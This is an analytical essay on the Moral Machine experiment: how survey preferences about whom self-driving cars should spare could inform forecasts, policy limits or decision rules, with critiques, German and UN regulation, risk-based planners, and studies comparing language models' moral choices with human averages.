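The team has estimated how much participants care about number, age and legality, and the manufacturer wants to know what it may do with the estimates. It could use them to forecast how the public will react to its cars, to rule out policies the public would not tolerate, or to write the rule that the cars follow. These uses need different evidence, and all but the forecast also need a moral premise.

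### Forecasts, limits and rules

Suppose one of the manufacturer's cars kills a child because its software favoured two pensioners. The number of people who would then refuse to ride in such a car is a factual matter, and the company can try to estimate it without deciding whether those people would be right. To base the estimate on answers to dilemmas, it needs evidence that those answers correlate with reactions to real crashes, from a sample that includes the people whose reactions matter.

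Awad and colleagues predict that a strong backlash will "inevitably occur" the day a car sacrifices children. This is plausible, but they recorded choices between pictures, not anger at a company. In experiments, hypothetical answers have predicted real choices only modestly. Awad and colleagues also argue that their visitors resemble the people likely to buy the first driverless cars. That resemblance makes the data much more useful for forecasting sales than for predicting the reactions of people who will never buy the car but must cross the road in front of it, such as pensioners.

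The results could also limit which rules a regulator tries to impose. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, three of the Moral Machine's makers, argued in 2016 that a rule that minimised deaths in crashes might increase deaths overall if people disliked it enough to put off buying self-driving cars. Furey and Hill (2020) quote the passage in *MIT's moral machine project is a psychological roadblock to self-driving cars*.

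Some invented figures show how the argument works. Human drivers kill 1,000 people a year in a region. Self-driving cars would kill 200 a year under a rule the public dislikes and 205 under a rule it likes. If the unpopular rule delays the switch by one year, 795 more people die that year than would have died under the popular rule. The unpopular rule then saves five lives a year, so it takes 159 years to make up for those deaths.

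To use this argument, a regulator needs to know how long the rule itself, rather than the cars' price or reliability, would delay their adoption. It also has to accept the moral premise that saving more lives overall justifies a worse rule. On its own, that premise would justify too much. If enough buyers refused any car that protected homeless people and executives equally, it would favour giving in to them. The regulator therefore also has to decide which preferences to ignore entirely.

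The most demanding use of the results is to write the rule itself. The manufacturer would need to know how people weigh the attributes against each other in the situations its cars will be in, and the Moral Machine barely measured the trade-off between number and age. The manufacturer would also need a reason to think that doing what most people prefer is right, or at least legitimate.

### What the Moral Machine's authors claim

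Awad and colleagues mostly present their data as a forecast of public reaction and a limit on which rules would be workable. They argue that any agreement among ethicists on how self-driving cars should behave would be useless if citizens rejected it and stayed away from the cars. Policymakers should therefore at least know what the public thinks, they say, though its preferences should not necessarily be the "primary arbiter" of policy. They add that their self-selected sample cannot settle what the public prefers.

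"The Moral Machine experiment" calls the preferences for sparing humans, more lives and the young "building blocks" for discussion, though policymakers may reject them. It argues that a government that refuses to give children priority should be ready to explain why.

This position is moderate, and several critics attack a bolder one, but the article gives them some reason to. Near the end, Awad and colleagues describe machine ethics as a chance to decide as a community what is right, and to make sure that machines "unerringly follow these moral preferences". Few people would object if this means the preferences a community settles on after debate, but if it means the ones the website recorded, the survey results would become the rule for machines.

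### Learning a rule from votes

Three of the article's authors had already helped to design a system that would turn the survey into a rule. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, start from the observation that ethicists have disagreed about the correct principles for centuries. They propose to let people's opinions stand in for those principles, in four steps:

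1. Collect votes. People compare pairs of outcomes. The dataset contains 18,254,285 comparisons by 1,303,778 visitors to the Moral Machine, an average of 14 each.
2. Learn each voter's preferences. Software fits a model that predicts how the voter would judge any pair, including pairs she never saw.
3. Summarise. The software combines these models into a single model of all the voters.
4. Aggregate. When a car meets a dilemma, the software uses the summary to work out how the voters would rank the available options, then applies a voting rule.

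The car would reach the fourth step only after every technical way of avoiding the dilemma had failed and no law had settled it.

Like the model that Sivill examined, the version they built scores each outcome x with a weighted sum of its features, which gives its average utility μ(x). The utility a voter feels at any moment varies around that average, following a normal distribution with a variance of ½. The difference between two such utilities has a variance of 1, so

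P(a voter prefers a to b) = Φ(μ(a) − μ(b))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages differ by 0.5, the model predicts that 69% will vote for the better option.

Different voting rules often produce different winners when there are more than two options. Suppose 40% of voters rank the options A-B-C, 35% rank them C-B-A and 25% rank them B-C-A. A wins under plurality voting because it has the most first places. B wins under a Borda count that gives two points for first place and one for second, with 125 points per 100 voters against 95 for C and 80 for A.

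Noothigattu and colleagues prove that this problem disappears in their system. Any rule that treats all voters alike, treats all options alike and never penalises an option for moving up in somebody's ranking will include the option with the highest average utility among its winners. This is because, in their model, a ranking that puts the option with the higher average above another option is at least as common as the same ranking with the two swapped. A rule that meets the three conditions therefore cannot choose the weaker option without also choosing the stronger one. The car only has to calculate each option's average utility and choose the option with the highest.

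The proof is sound, but it depends on summarizing the voters with a model that gives each option one average utility. In the example, B beats both A and C in head-to-head votes yet has the fewest first places. This model cannot reproduce that pattern, because the option with the highest average utility must also get the most first places. The voting rules agree because the summary has removed some of the disagreement between voters.

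Summarising can even overturn a majority. Suppose the software averages the voters' weights, and three people compare sparing three pensioners with sparing one child. For two of them, the difference in utility is 0.2 in favour of the pensioners, so they would spare the pensioners about 58% of the time. For the third, it is 1.0 in favour of the child, so she would spare the pensioners about 16% of the time. The average difference is 0.2 in favour of the child, so the car spares the child although two of the three voters favour the pensioners. This happens because averaging gives more influence to a voter who rarely hesitates than to one who finds the case hard.

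The system does have a useful kind of consistency. Under the Borda count, removing losing options can change the winner. If half the voters rank five options x-u-v-y-w and the other half rank them y-w-x-u-v, x wins. If u and v, which nobody ranked first, are removed, y wins. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that this cannot happen when the rankings come from their model. This matters for a car because its available options change from moment to moment.

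People could also vote dishonestly. *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022) extends the method to other ways of comparing options and finds that many well-known voting rules still pick the same option. But very few rules resist manipulation when voters may submit any ranking. A public website would be an easy target for a campaign by cyclists or a car company.

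Noothigattu and colleagues cite an argument by Conitzer and others that combining many people's views may give morally better results than any one person's, because individual mistakes cancel out. This holds when people err in different directions, but adding voters does not remove a prejudice that most of them share.

Freedman and colleagues used votes more cautiously, in matching kidney donors with patients. They used answers from 289 online workers to give each of eight types of patient a weight, but the weights only broke ties between plans that already matched the greatest possible number of patients. A mistaken preference can do less harm there because it cannot reduce the number of patients matched.

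### Whether preferences can justify a rule

Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019), in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, object that no rule follows from preferences alone. No valid argument leads from purely descriptive premises, such as "most people would spare the young", to a conclusion about what should be done, such as "cars should spare the young". Like Bigman and Gray, they use the example of race, since a car that followed a racist culture's preferences would be racist too. Designers can leave race out of the scenarios, but that is itself an ethical choice, and the results then describe the culture inaccurately and still lack a moral justification.

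Kim and colleagues reject the premise that machines ought to reflect observed human preferences, which a designer could use to turn measured preferences into a rule. Their reason is that most people cheat a little and whole societies have condoned slavery.

Their logic is right, but a defender of voting could start from a better premise, that a vote is a fair way to choose among morally permissible rules when the people who will bear the risks disagree about them. Slavery is not a counterexample to this premise, because it is not morally permissible. Noothigattu and colleagues come close to this view when they put legal constraints before the vote. But counting votes does not determine which options are permissible, so somebody still has to work that out.

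Kim and colleagues still see a use for surveys. In their approach, moral principles set conditions that an action must meet, and observation shows whether it meets them. For example, if a principle forbids imposing serious risks on people without their consent, researchers have to find out which risks people consent to. Kim and colleagues also warn against treating the "utilities" in preference models as measures of welfare. People may prefer an outcome out of prejudice, so the option with the highest modelled utility may not do the most good.

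LaCroix (2022), in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, criticises researchers who use dilemmas as a benchmark, which is a dataset combined with a measure of how well a machine performs on it. Philosophers change the details of a story until people's intuitions change, then look for the feature responsible, as Foot did with the tram driver and the judge. They conclude that a principle may explain these intuitions if you have them, which doesn't establish the correct answers needed to score a machine. A car that always matched the majority in the Moral Machine would get a perfect score, and this would include sparing executives over homeless people.

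Someone who thinks there are no moral facts may reply that agreement with the public is the best available measure of ethics. LaCroix accepts that the data would suit someone who only wants to measure social acceptability. He objects that researchers often measure acceptability and call it ethics, and he expects companies to do the same when they advertise an "ethical" car.

He goes too far in saying that dilemmas have no right answer by design. A hard question can still have an answer, and Foot thought the driver should steer towards the one man. Some of the Moral Machine's questions are not hard. If a car must kill either one man or a group of five that includes a similar man, and the options don't differ in any other way, software that steers it into the five is faulty. Engineers could use such cases to catch serious errors. But they would know the right answer from moral argument, and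 the votes would add little.

### Rules that apply to every car

An answer that seems acceptable for one crash may be a terrible rule for all crashes. Jaques argues in *Why the moral machine is a monster* that an algorithm is a policy, not a person. She imagines a supermarket car park where every car swerves away from children and towards the elderly, so that old people can no longer shop safely. If cars swerved onto the pavement to avoid anyone in the road, it would be safer to walk in the road. If they did not avoid jaywalkers, the rule would amount to a death penalty for jaywalking.

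The car park example is exaggerated, because cars would have to lose control constantly to put old people in such danger. But the argument also holds for tiny risks. Suppose a rule adds a one in 100 million chance of death each time a car passes an elderly woman, and 20 cars pass her every day. Over ten years, the added risk is about one in 1,400. A participant who looks at a single crash cannot see how the risk accumulates.

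The preference for larger groups has the same drawback. If every car protected the larger group, walking alone would become slightly more dangerous.

Researchers can ask about policies instead of crashes. Bigman and Gray did this, and most of their participants chose equal treatment. Jaques's argument is therefore a much stronger objection to building rules from single crashes than to consulting the public. Jaques would also have designers change the situation with guardrails, well-placed crossings and clear sightlines, and perhaps leave the remaining cases to chance. The Moral Machine did not offer its visitors any of these options.

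The law may also forbid a rule that most people like. Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights requires the law to protect everyone's right to life, and Article 14 forbids discrimination in the enjoyment of Convention rights. The Convention binds states rather than carmakers, but a state that let manufacturers build cars to hit old people rather than young ones would struggle to explain how it was protecting both. It could not defend itself by citing a survey, because these rights exist partly to protect people from majorities.

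This objection is strong against rules about age, gender or status, but weaker against a rule that reduces total deaths, because that rule does not single out a category of people.

### Whether the project created its own problem

In the 2016 research, people approved of cars that minimised deaths but wanted to buy cars that protected their passengers. Furey and Hill argue that the Moral Machine project is largely responsible for this conflict, because it shows people only cases where saving the most lives seems right.

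Furey and Hill offer other examples. Most people agree that you may let a trolley kill five strangers if the alternative is to turn it onto your own four children. Or suppose a self-driving car must hit one of two vehicles, and only one of the passengers is wearing a seat belt. Hitting the belted passenger's vehicle would probably cause fewer deaths, but it would punish her for being careful. They conclude that if morality does not always require the fewest deaths, a car can behave morally and still be one that people want to buy. They fear that the project's publicity puts people off self-driving cars, which would prevent many of the crashes now caused by human error.

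The timing counts against the claim that the project created the conflict. The research reporting the conflict came out in 2016, the year the website opened, so the site can hardly have shaped the results. Furey and Hill concede that the public debate goes back to at least 2012. Their evidence for the project's influence is that attention rose sharply around 2016 and that the site ranked high in Google searches. They do not compare the site's users with non-users. Researchers could settle the matter by randomly assigning people to play the game or do something else, then asking whether they would buy a self-driving car.

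Visitors to the site also considered more than the number of lives at stake. They spared lawful pedestrians over jaywalkers about two-thirds of the time, which is the kind of judgement the seat belt case is meant to bring out. In the case of the children, a parent may have a special permission to protect her own family that a manufacturer lacks, because it has duties to everybody on the road.

Furey and Hill's point about ambiguous pictures is better supported. When one of them asked relatives to try the site, some thought a figure with a medical symbol was a doctor and others thought it was a patient, and they judged the case differently as a result.

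### The German rules

The German Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving published its rules in 2017. Rule 7 puts the protection of human life above that of animals in a dilemma, which about 79% of the Moral Machine's decisions agreed with. Rule 9 covers crashes that a car cannot avoid, and makes four statements:

- Cars must not distinguish between people by personal features such as age, gender, or physical or mental constitution.
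- Nobody may offset one victim against another.
- It may be acceptable to program all cars so that fewer people get hurt.
- People who take part in creating a traffic risk must not sacrifice those who do not.

Awad and colleagues point out that the ban on using age conflicts with their visitors' strong preference for sparing the young. They also think their results show strong public agreement with programming that spares the greater number of people, an option Rule 9 leaves open.

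The ban on offsetting victims seems to contradict the permission to reduce injuries. One way to reconcile them is to distinguish a general policy from a decision about particular people. Before any crash, nobody knows whether they will be in the larger group or the smaller one, so a policy that reduces injuries could make everybody safer. Offsetting would mean deciding that one identified person must die to save the others. This distinction is hard to maintain in practice, because the software applies the general policy to identified people. The policy also benefits somebody who usually walks alone less than somebody who usually walks in a group.

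In the team's dilemma with three elderly pedestrians and one child, Rule 9 excludes age from the decision. That leaves the numbers, three people against one, and whether the child is involved. If she is standing on the pavement, the rule's protection for uninvolved people counts against swerving into her.

### From certain deaths to risks

Visitors to the Moral Machine knew every character's identity and fate, but a car has to estimate both. A rule about whom to spare cannot help if the car has not recognised a person. In 2018, a self-driving car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg while she was walking her bicycle in the street. According to LaCroix, the car had apparently alternated between classifying her as a vehicle, a person and another object.

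Even a machine with perfect recognition usually has to choose between risks. Suppose a car can steer left, which exposes three people to a 4% risk of death each, or right, which exposes one other person to a 10% risk.

| Criterion | Left | Right | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths | 0.12 | 0.10 | Right |
| Highest individual risk | 4% | 10% | Left |
| Chance that anyone dies, if the three people's fates are independent | 11.5% | 10% | Right |
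| Chance that anyone dies, if the three live or die together | 4% | 10% | Left |

We can't tell from someone's choice to spare five people over one, when the deaths are certain, whether she would accept 0.02 extra expected deaths to avoid putting a single person at a 10% risk. In the two-rocket experiment that Nelkin and colleagues describe, participants favoured spreading a risk over four people, but the expected number of deaths was the same either way.

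Some engineers have built such criteria into software. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, describe a planner that works as follows:

1. It generates many possible paths for the car.
2. For each path and each road user, it multiplies the probability of a collision by the estimated harm, on a scale from 0 to 1.
3. It rejects paths that exceed a maximum acceptable risk, unless there is no alternative.
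4. It calculates a cost for each remaining path, follows the cheapest, and starts again a moment later.

The estimate of harm comes from American crash records and depends on the speeds and masses of those involved, the angle and area of impact, and whether a person has a vehicle around her. It ignores age and gender. The cost normally includes comfort and progress towards the destination, but when no acceptable path exists the planner considers only risk:

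risk cost = w₁B + w₂E + w₃M − w₁R

B is the average risk across all road users. E is the average difference in risk between pairs of them, so it rises when the risks are unequal. M is the greatest harm that anybody could suffer, however unlikely, raised to a power that reduces its influence. R gives less weight to the risks of people who are responsible for the danger, for example because they broke a traffic rule. (The printed equation repeats B at the end, but the text makes clear that R belongs there.)

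We can apply this formula to the left-or-right case, assuming that any collision would be fatal, the four people are the only road users, the car is empty and nobody is at fault.

| Term | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| B (average risk) | 0.030 | 0.025 |
| E (inequality) | 0.020 | 0.050 |
| M (greatest harm) | 1 | 1 |

With equal weights, the planner steers left. It steers right only if the weight on average risk is more than six times the weight on inequality. The term M makes no difference, because it ignores probability and either path could kill somebody. A low enough limit on acceptable risk, such as 5% per person, would make the planner reject the right-hand path before it compared any costs.

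With E in the formula, the choice between two paths can also depend on how many safe people the sensors happen to detect. If the scene includes 16 more bystanders who are in no danger on either path, B falls to 0.006 for left and 0.005 for right, and E falls to about 0.0107 and 0.0100. Right is now better on both terms, so the planner switches from left to right although nobody's risk has changed.

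The responsibility term, R, also has a problem. Geisslinger and colleagues say that their choice of weight stops the planner from ever trying to increase a responsible person's risk for no benefit. But R, as printed, is a sum over road users, while B is an average. In a scene with ten road users, the planner can therefore reduce the sum of these two terms by raising the risk of anyone whose share of responsibility exceeds one tenth. Dividing R by the number of road users would fix this.

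Geisslinger and colleagues ran the ethical planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios, with equal weights and without the responsibility term, and compared it with a selfish planner that minimised only the car's own risk. Among the 100 highest risks for each group, the car's own were similar under both planners, while those of other road users, especially pedestrians and cyclists, were considerably lower under the ethical planner. The harm to other road users in simulated accidents was about the same under both, though there were few accidents. The simulations support the claim that such a planner can shift risk away from vulnerable people, but they do not show that equal weights are right.

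The engineers leave the weights and the maximum risk for society to decide, and plan studies of what users would choose. The team's survey would be better suited to this than to asking who should die, because participants could compare paths like left and right directly. Adopting the popular weights would still require a moral argument. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) proposes a planner that can switch between minimising risk from the perspectives of different road users, so somebody would also have to decide whose perspective the car should take.

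### What regulators ask for in 2026

On 24 June 2026, a forum of the UN Economic Commission for Europe adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems. Manufacturers must use a safety management system and a safety case to show that their systems do not pose an unreasonable risk (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, describes a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a vehicle is safe enough to go on the market. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle regulations, lists the regulation as UN Regulation 185, covering passenger and goods vehicles as well as some light ones.

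The forum adopted a parallel Global Technical Regulation at the same session. The proposal, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), requires manufacturers to test their systems in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and to monitor and report on them once they are in use. Sidley notes that the draft does not prescribe a single measure of performance.

After adoption, a UN Regulation takes effect on the date it specifies, and only in countries that have not objected or declared that they will not apply it from that date (United Nations, 2026). Autonomous Vehicle International, a trade publication, reported that this one would enter into force in about a month. In FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the motoring federation's advocacy director calls the two regulations a beginning and warns against treating them as definitive proof that the technology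 is safe.

None of these duties requires a manufacturer to show that its car's decisions match the public's views on whom to spare. A manufacturer could still use survey results indirectly in its safety case, because what counts as "unreasonable" risk is partly a matter of judgement. If it chose its planner's weights after consulting the public, it could explain that choice to a regulator, but it would have to show separately that the car recognises pedestrians and stops for them.

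Before the team hands over its estimates, it should ask the manufacturer which use it has in mind and make the corresponding checks.

| Use | Checks on the evidence | Checks on the moral argument |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast public reaction | The sample includes buyers and the people who share the road with them. Answers predict reactions to real or realistically described crashes. Different question formats give similar results. | None for the forecast itself |
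| Limit what policy can impose | The forecast passes its own checks. Researchers have estimated how long the rule would delay adoption and how many lives the delay would cost. | There is a reason to accept a worse rule for wider use. Prejudices have no veto. |
| Fix the decision rule | Participants have traded the attributes against each other directly and judged risks as well as certain deaths. Their answers are stable. The combined model matches real majorities, and organised voting cannot distort it. | There is an argument for letting votes choose among permissible rules. The rule respects the law and human rights, and its effects are acceptable when every car follows it. |

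## Comparing language models with human preferences

Suppose a supplier offers the manufacturer a language model to help its cars decide how to move, and advertises the model as close to human values. Language models are programs such as ChatGPT that write text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The supplier's evidence may well come from the Moral Machine, because researchers now give language models similar dilemmas and compare their answers with those of the website's visitors.

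### Distance from the human average

Takemoto (2024), in *The moral machine experiment on large language models*, introduced this method with four models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama 2. It works as follows:

1. Software generates thousands of car dilemmas that vary the Moral Machine's nine attributes, and describes each one in words.
2. The model picks one of the two outcomes in each dilemma.
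3. The researcher uses these choices to estimate the model's AMCE for each attribute.
4. The researcher calculates how far the model's nine AMCEs are from the human ones.

The last step treats each set of AMCEs as a vector, or ordered list of numbers, and applies the ordinary formula for the distance between two points:

D = √[(m₁ − h₁)² + (m₂ − h₂)² + … + (m₉ − h₉)²]

Here m is the model's AMCE for an attribute and h is the human one. D is zero only if all nine match.

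Two models can be equally far from the human preference vector for opposite reasons. The models below match the Moral Machine's visitors on every attribute except number and age.

| | AMCE for number | AMCE for age | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visitors | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0 |
| Model A | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| Model B | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.28 |

Model A responds too strongly to number and too weakly to age, and Model B does the reverse. If a supplier reports only each model's distance from human preferences, the manufacturer cannot tell the two models apart.

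The distance depends on the strength of a preference as well as its direction. A model that answered at random would have nine AMCEs of about zero, which is 1.07 from the published human effects. A model that always sided with the majority of visitors' decisions on the six character attributes would have an AMCE of 1 for each of them and be at least 1.6 away, so by this measure it would match people less closely than the random model.

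Takemoto found that the models broadly shared people's preferences for saving humans over pets and for saving more lives, but tended to make more uncompromising choices. The human vector averages the choices of millions of visitors who disagreed with one another, so a person who always applied the same preferences would also be far from it. A large distance between a model and the human vector may therefore reflect little more than the difference between one consistent decision-maker and a crowd.

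### What the distance inherits

The distance also depends on every choice that went into the human figures. Awad and colleagues expected five of the nine effects to halve once they included dilemmas with similar groups on both sides. Halving those effects moves the vector for the same visitors 0.43 from the published one, without counting the expected rise in the three situational effects. A model that answered exactly as people do would therefore appear at least 0.43 away from them if a researcher tested it on the wider set of dilemmas but kept the published human figures.

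The measured effect of group size on a model's choices is also comparable with the effect on people's choices only if both sets of dilemmas have the same mix of small and large differences in group size.

The formula gives all nine attributes equal weight, whether or not anyone thinks a machine should use them. A model that ignored age, gender and fitness, as Germany's Rule 9 requires, but matched the visitors on everything else would have a distance of 0.53. It could reduce that distance by favouring athletes over large people.

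### Whether larger models come closer

In *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, bin Ahmad and Takemoto (2025) tested 52 models. They found that proprietary models, and open models with more than 10 billion parameters (the values that training adjusts), matched human preferences relatively closely.

*Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026) extended the comparison to 75 model configurations, ranging from 0.27 billion to a trillion parameters. Some configurations are the same model with extended reasoning switched on or off; when it is on, the model works through a problem before answering. Standard models judged 10,000 dilemmas each, while reasoning models judged 5,000 because they take longer.

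Larger models were closer to the human vector. Writing S for size, the fitted relationship is

D ∝ S^−0.10

so a model with ten times as many parameters is about 21% closer. At that rate, halving the distance takes roughly 1,000 times as many parameters.

Model size accounts for about half of the variation in distance from human preferences (R² = 0.50, with both on logarithmic scales). The typical gap between a model and the fitted line is about as large as the effect of a tenfold change in size, so the manufacturer shouldn't assume that a particular large model matches people better than a smaller one.

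In Takemoto's simplest regression, the predicted distance from the human vector is about 1.4 for a model with one billion parameters and about 0.7 for a model with a trillion. If the human vector is the published one, random answers would be 1.07 away from it, and the fitted line crosses that distance at about 16 billion parameters. Below that size, the typical model matched people less well than random answers would have. Its answers must have followed a pattern that differed from the human one in strength or direction.

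Extended reasoning also brought models closer to human preferences, mainly the small ones. The regression implies a reduction in distance of about 30% at one billion parameters but only 9% at 100 billion. Release date made no detectable difference once the analysis accounted for size, though 95% of the models came out in 2024 or 2025, which leaves little time for a trend to appear.

The data support the claim that larger models' AMCEs are closer to those of the Moral Machine's visitors. This is narrower than Takemoto's description of the result as the emergence of more reliable moral judgement. Takemoto acknowledges that nobody has yet shown that closer AMCEs mean better judgement in practice, that the visitors came mostly from Western countries, and that larger models tend to have other advantages, such as bigger training budgets. In addition, the sizes of the proprietary models are estimates.

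Another possible explanation is that models learned the human results from their training text. Takemoto argues that models are unlikely to have seen the exact dilemmas, because software generated them from a vast number of combinations. This is a good reason to doubt that models memorised individual dilemmas. But many articles have reported that people favour the young and the law-abiding, and a larger model may retain more of this coverage.

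### From "whom to spare" to "whom to assist first"

Ng and Kasneci applied the human results to decisions that don't involve cars. They asked four language models (GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1, Mistral Large and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite) to act as a robot choosing which of two parties to help first. The robot worked in care, education or public services, and chose between many people and few, young people and old, or people of higher and lower status.

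Each of the nine scenarios had versions for the United States, China, Japan and Mexico, written in the local language, and each version came in four prompt styles. Each model answered every prompt 100 times, which gave the audit 57,600 decisions.

The researchers wanted to know whether a model's answers varied between countries as the Moral Machine's did. American visitors, for example, had a stronger preference for larger groups than Japanese visitors, so a model should favour the larger group more often in American English than in Japanese. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau:

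τ = (pairs of countries in the human order − pairs in the reverse order) / all pairs

A τ of 1 means complete agreement, −1 means complete reversal, and ties pull the value towards zero. Across 864 pairs, τ was 0.086. Mistral Large reached 0.315, while the other three models were between −0.051 and 0.069.

One reason was that models often favoured the larger group all 100 times in every language, which left no differences between countries to compare. Ng and Kasneci point out that visitors from all four countries also favoured larger groups on average, so the models' preference was not opposite to the public's. They object that the models' answers did not reflect how much the strength of that preference varied.

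The human scores may not be comparable with the models' results in these scenarios. "Many against few" means three residents with dementia against one in the care scenario and three wheelchair users against one in the hotel evacuation. In the education scenario it means five failing students against two, so the ratio falls from 3 to 2.5 while the difference rises from two to three. The losing side suffers a night of distress, lung damage or a failed course, whereas the human scores come from choices about who dies. The human scores are also rescaled preference strengths, while the models' results are percentages of choices.

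Ng and Kasneci reply that they compare only the order of the countries, which does not require the two scales to share units. They also argue that both settings involve deciding whose needs come first when not everyone can be helped. They acknowledge the risk of a "portability trap", in which a tool built for one social setting misleads in another, and say they cannot verify whether the human order stays the same when the harms are non-fatal.

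Comparing the order of countries solves the problem of units, but a more serious problem is that the order may change with the setting. Japanese visitors had the weakest preference for saving larger groups from a car, but they might not have the weakest preference for giving a therapy session to three people instead of one. The models' own answers varied widely with the setting. In Chinese, they strongly favoured the child over the grandparent in 14 of 16 sets of answers to the care scenario, but favoured the older adult in 13 of 16 sets for the public service scenario. If people's answers also depend on the setting, a ranking of countries based on crashes is the wrong standard for some of these scenarios. Asking people in the four countries the same nine questions would settle this.

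Even a model that imitated the visitors perfectly would not score a τ of 1. On age, the human averages imply that visitors favor the younger side about 74% of the time in the United States, 75% in Mexico, 70% in Japan and 67% in China. A model with these probabilities would often rank the countries in the wrong order in samples of 100 answers, and its expected τ would be about 0.5. Mistral Large's 0.315 is therefore better than it first appears, although the other models still show almost no agreement.

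The larger, younger or higher-status side was always option A, so a tendency to choose A could distort the results. Ng and Kasneci tested for this by subtracting 5 or 10 percentage points from every result. No pair of countries changed order, but subtracting the same amount from every result can never change their order. The test would miss a tendency that is stronger in one language than another, which only swapping the options would reveal.

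Agreement also depended on the style of prompt, rising to 0.319 when the prompt described which side people in the country tended to favour, along with exceptions. Since the researchers based these descriptions on the human scores, the prompt partly revealed the answer. Ng and Kasneci argue that this doesn't explain the improvement, because it varied between models and reversed for "many against few". This suggests that the models did not simply copy the hints, but it doesn't show that they could have found the human order without them.

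### Orderly averages from disorderly answers

A distance or a rank correlation summarises a model's choices but does not measure whether they are consistent. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) tested consistency in *Do large language models rank moral values?* by checking for transitivity, the property that lets researchers place people's preferences on a single scale.

The researchers took short descriptions of wrongs from an existing collection. The wrongs violate seven moral principles, such as physical care, fairness and loyalty. For example, a boy setting traps to kill stray cats violates physical care. Each model read two descriptions at a time and said which was morally worse. The seven principles make 21 pairs. The researchers sorted the descriptions into six sets of pairs, according to how serious human raters had judged each wrong. They presented each set twice, swapping the order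 of the descriptions in each pair, so five models gave 60 sets of choices.

The researchers did not ask each question repeatedly. They read the probabilities that the model assigned to "1" and "2" as the first token (the unit of text a model produces at each step) of its answer. They then tested each set in three ways:

| Test | Sets that passed |
|---|---|
| One ranking predicts the more probable answer, or a tie, in every pair | 36 of 60 |
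| One ranking predicts every answer with a probability of at least 90% | 8 of 60 |
| A mixture of several rankings reproduces all the probabilities | 13 of 60 |

Only 0.24% of the possible patterns of preference over 21 pairs are transitive, so 36 transitive sets out of 60 is far more than expected by chance. GPT-5.2 did best, passing the first test in 10 of its 12 sets and the second in 6.

The order of the descriptions affected the results much more than it should. In 26 of 30 comparisons, reversing the order changed the ranking or the way the answers failed to form one. Some changes were small, such as two neighbouring principles swapping places, but others were drastic. In one of Grok's sets, reversing the order moved violations of physical care from the worst of the seven to the second least bad.

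When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models appeared to have an orderly ranking, with physical care first and loyalty last. Averaging can create such a ranking from answers that contain none, as in this invented case with three wrongs:

| | A worse than B | B worse than C | A worse than C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original order | 90% | 90% | 10% |
| Reversed order | 30% | 30% | 94% |
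| Average | 60% | 60% | 52% |

Each of the first two rows is a cycle. In the original order, A is worse than B, B is worse than C, and C is worse than A. The reversed order produces the opposite cycle. Yet in the averages, A ranks worst, then B, then C.

The averaged ranking may also reflect the particular descriptions used. Human raters judged the physical-care violations more serious than the loyalty violations in every set, so a model could rank physical care first by responding to severity, without giving that principle general priority.

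These results do not show that language models are less consistent than people. Researchers can only estimate a person's probabilities from repeated answers, so their tests for people allow for random variation. A model's probabilities are exact, and even a small departure from the rule counts as a failure. People's moral judgements also shift with the order in which they read scenarios.

The main limitation is that the researchers switched off the models' reasoning, because they could not extract the probabilities after it. Earlier studies have found that models sometimes reach different conclusions when they can elaborate first, and the reasoning models in Takemoto's study were closer to the human averages. It is still unknown whether reasoning would also make the rankings more stable.

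### What is right, what people do and what the model would do

A model's answer also depends on whether the question is about what is right, what people do or what the model itself would do. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) compared these three questions using the whistleblower's dilemma, in which someone must decide whether to report a crime. The crime ranged from minor to critical, and the culprit from a stranger to a family member. The study gave six models 1,296 prompts, including several wordings of each case.

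| Question | Share of answers in favour of reporting |
|---|---|
| Is it right to report it? | Above 90% on average |
| Do people report it? | Around 50% |
| Do you report it? | Above 90% on average |

The models predicted that people would often protect a friend or relative, but this barely affected the models' answers about what they would do themselves. The researchers see a risk that such models will give advice that seems detached from how people act. The difference is not necessarily a fault, since someone who thinks people should report serious crimes may also expect many of them not to. People's judgments can also differ from what they say they would do, as Tassy and colleagues found when students said they would make sacrifices they had called unacceptable.

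The study provides little evidence on whether the predictions were accurate. Four people judged 80 of the cases, and their answers correlated strongly with the models' predictions. But they judged whether each case should be reported, not whether people would report it. The models' answers about themselves also might not match how they would act when controlling software.

Researchers comparing models with Moral Machine visitors should ask the models what the car should do, since that is the question visitors answered. A model might match the human averages when asked to predict what most visitors chose, but not when asked what is right. The supplier should say which question produced its result.

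### What the manufacturer can conclude from a match

If the supplier's model has a distance close to zero, the manufacturer can conclude that, in these dilemmas and with this wording, the model spared each kind of group about as often as the visitors did. This comparison can detect gross errors, such as a model that spares pets over people. The wording matters because Oh and Demberg found in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that changes to the prompt can alter how closely a model matches people.

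A match in AMCEs would not show how the model trades one attribute against another. The people of Agetown and Numbertown had the same AMCEs for number and age, but made opposite choices between two elderly people and one child. If one model followed Agetown's rules and another followed Numbertown's, the distance between their AMCEs could be zero, but they could still steer a car in opposite directions.

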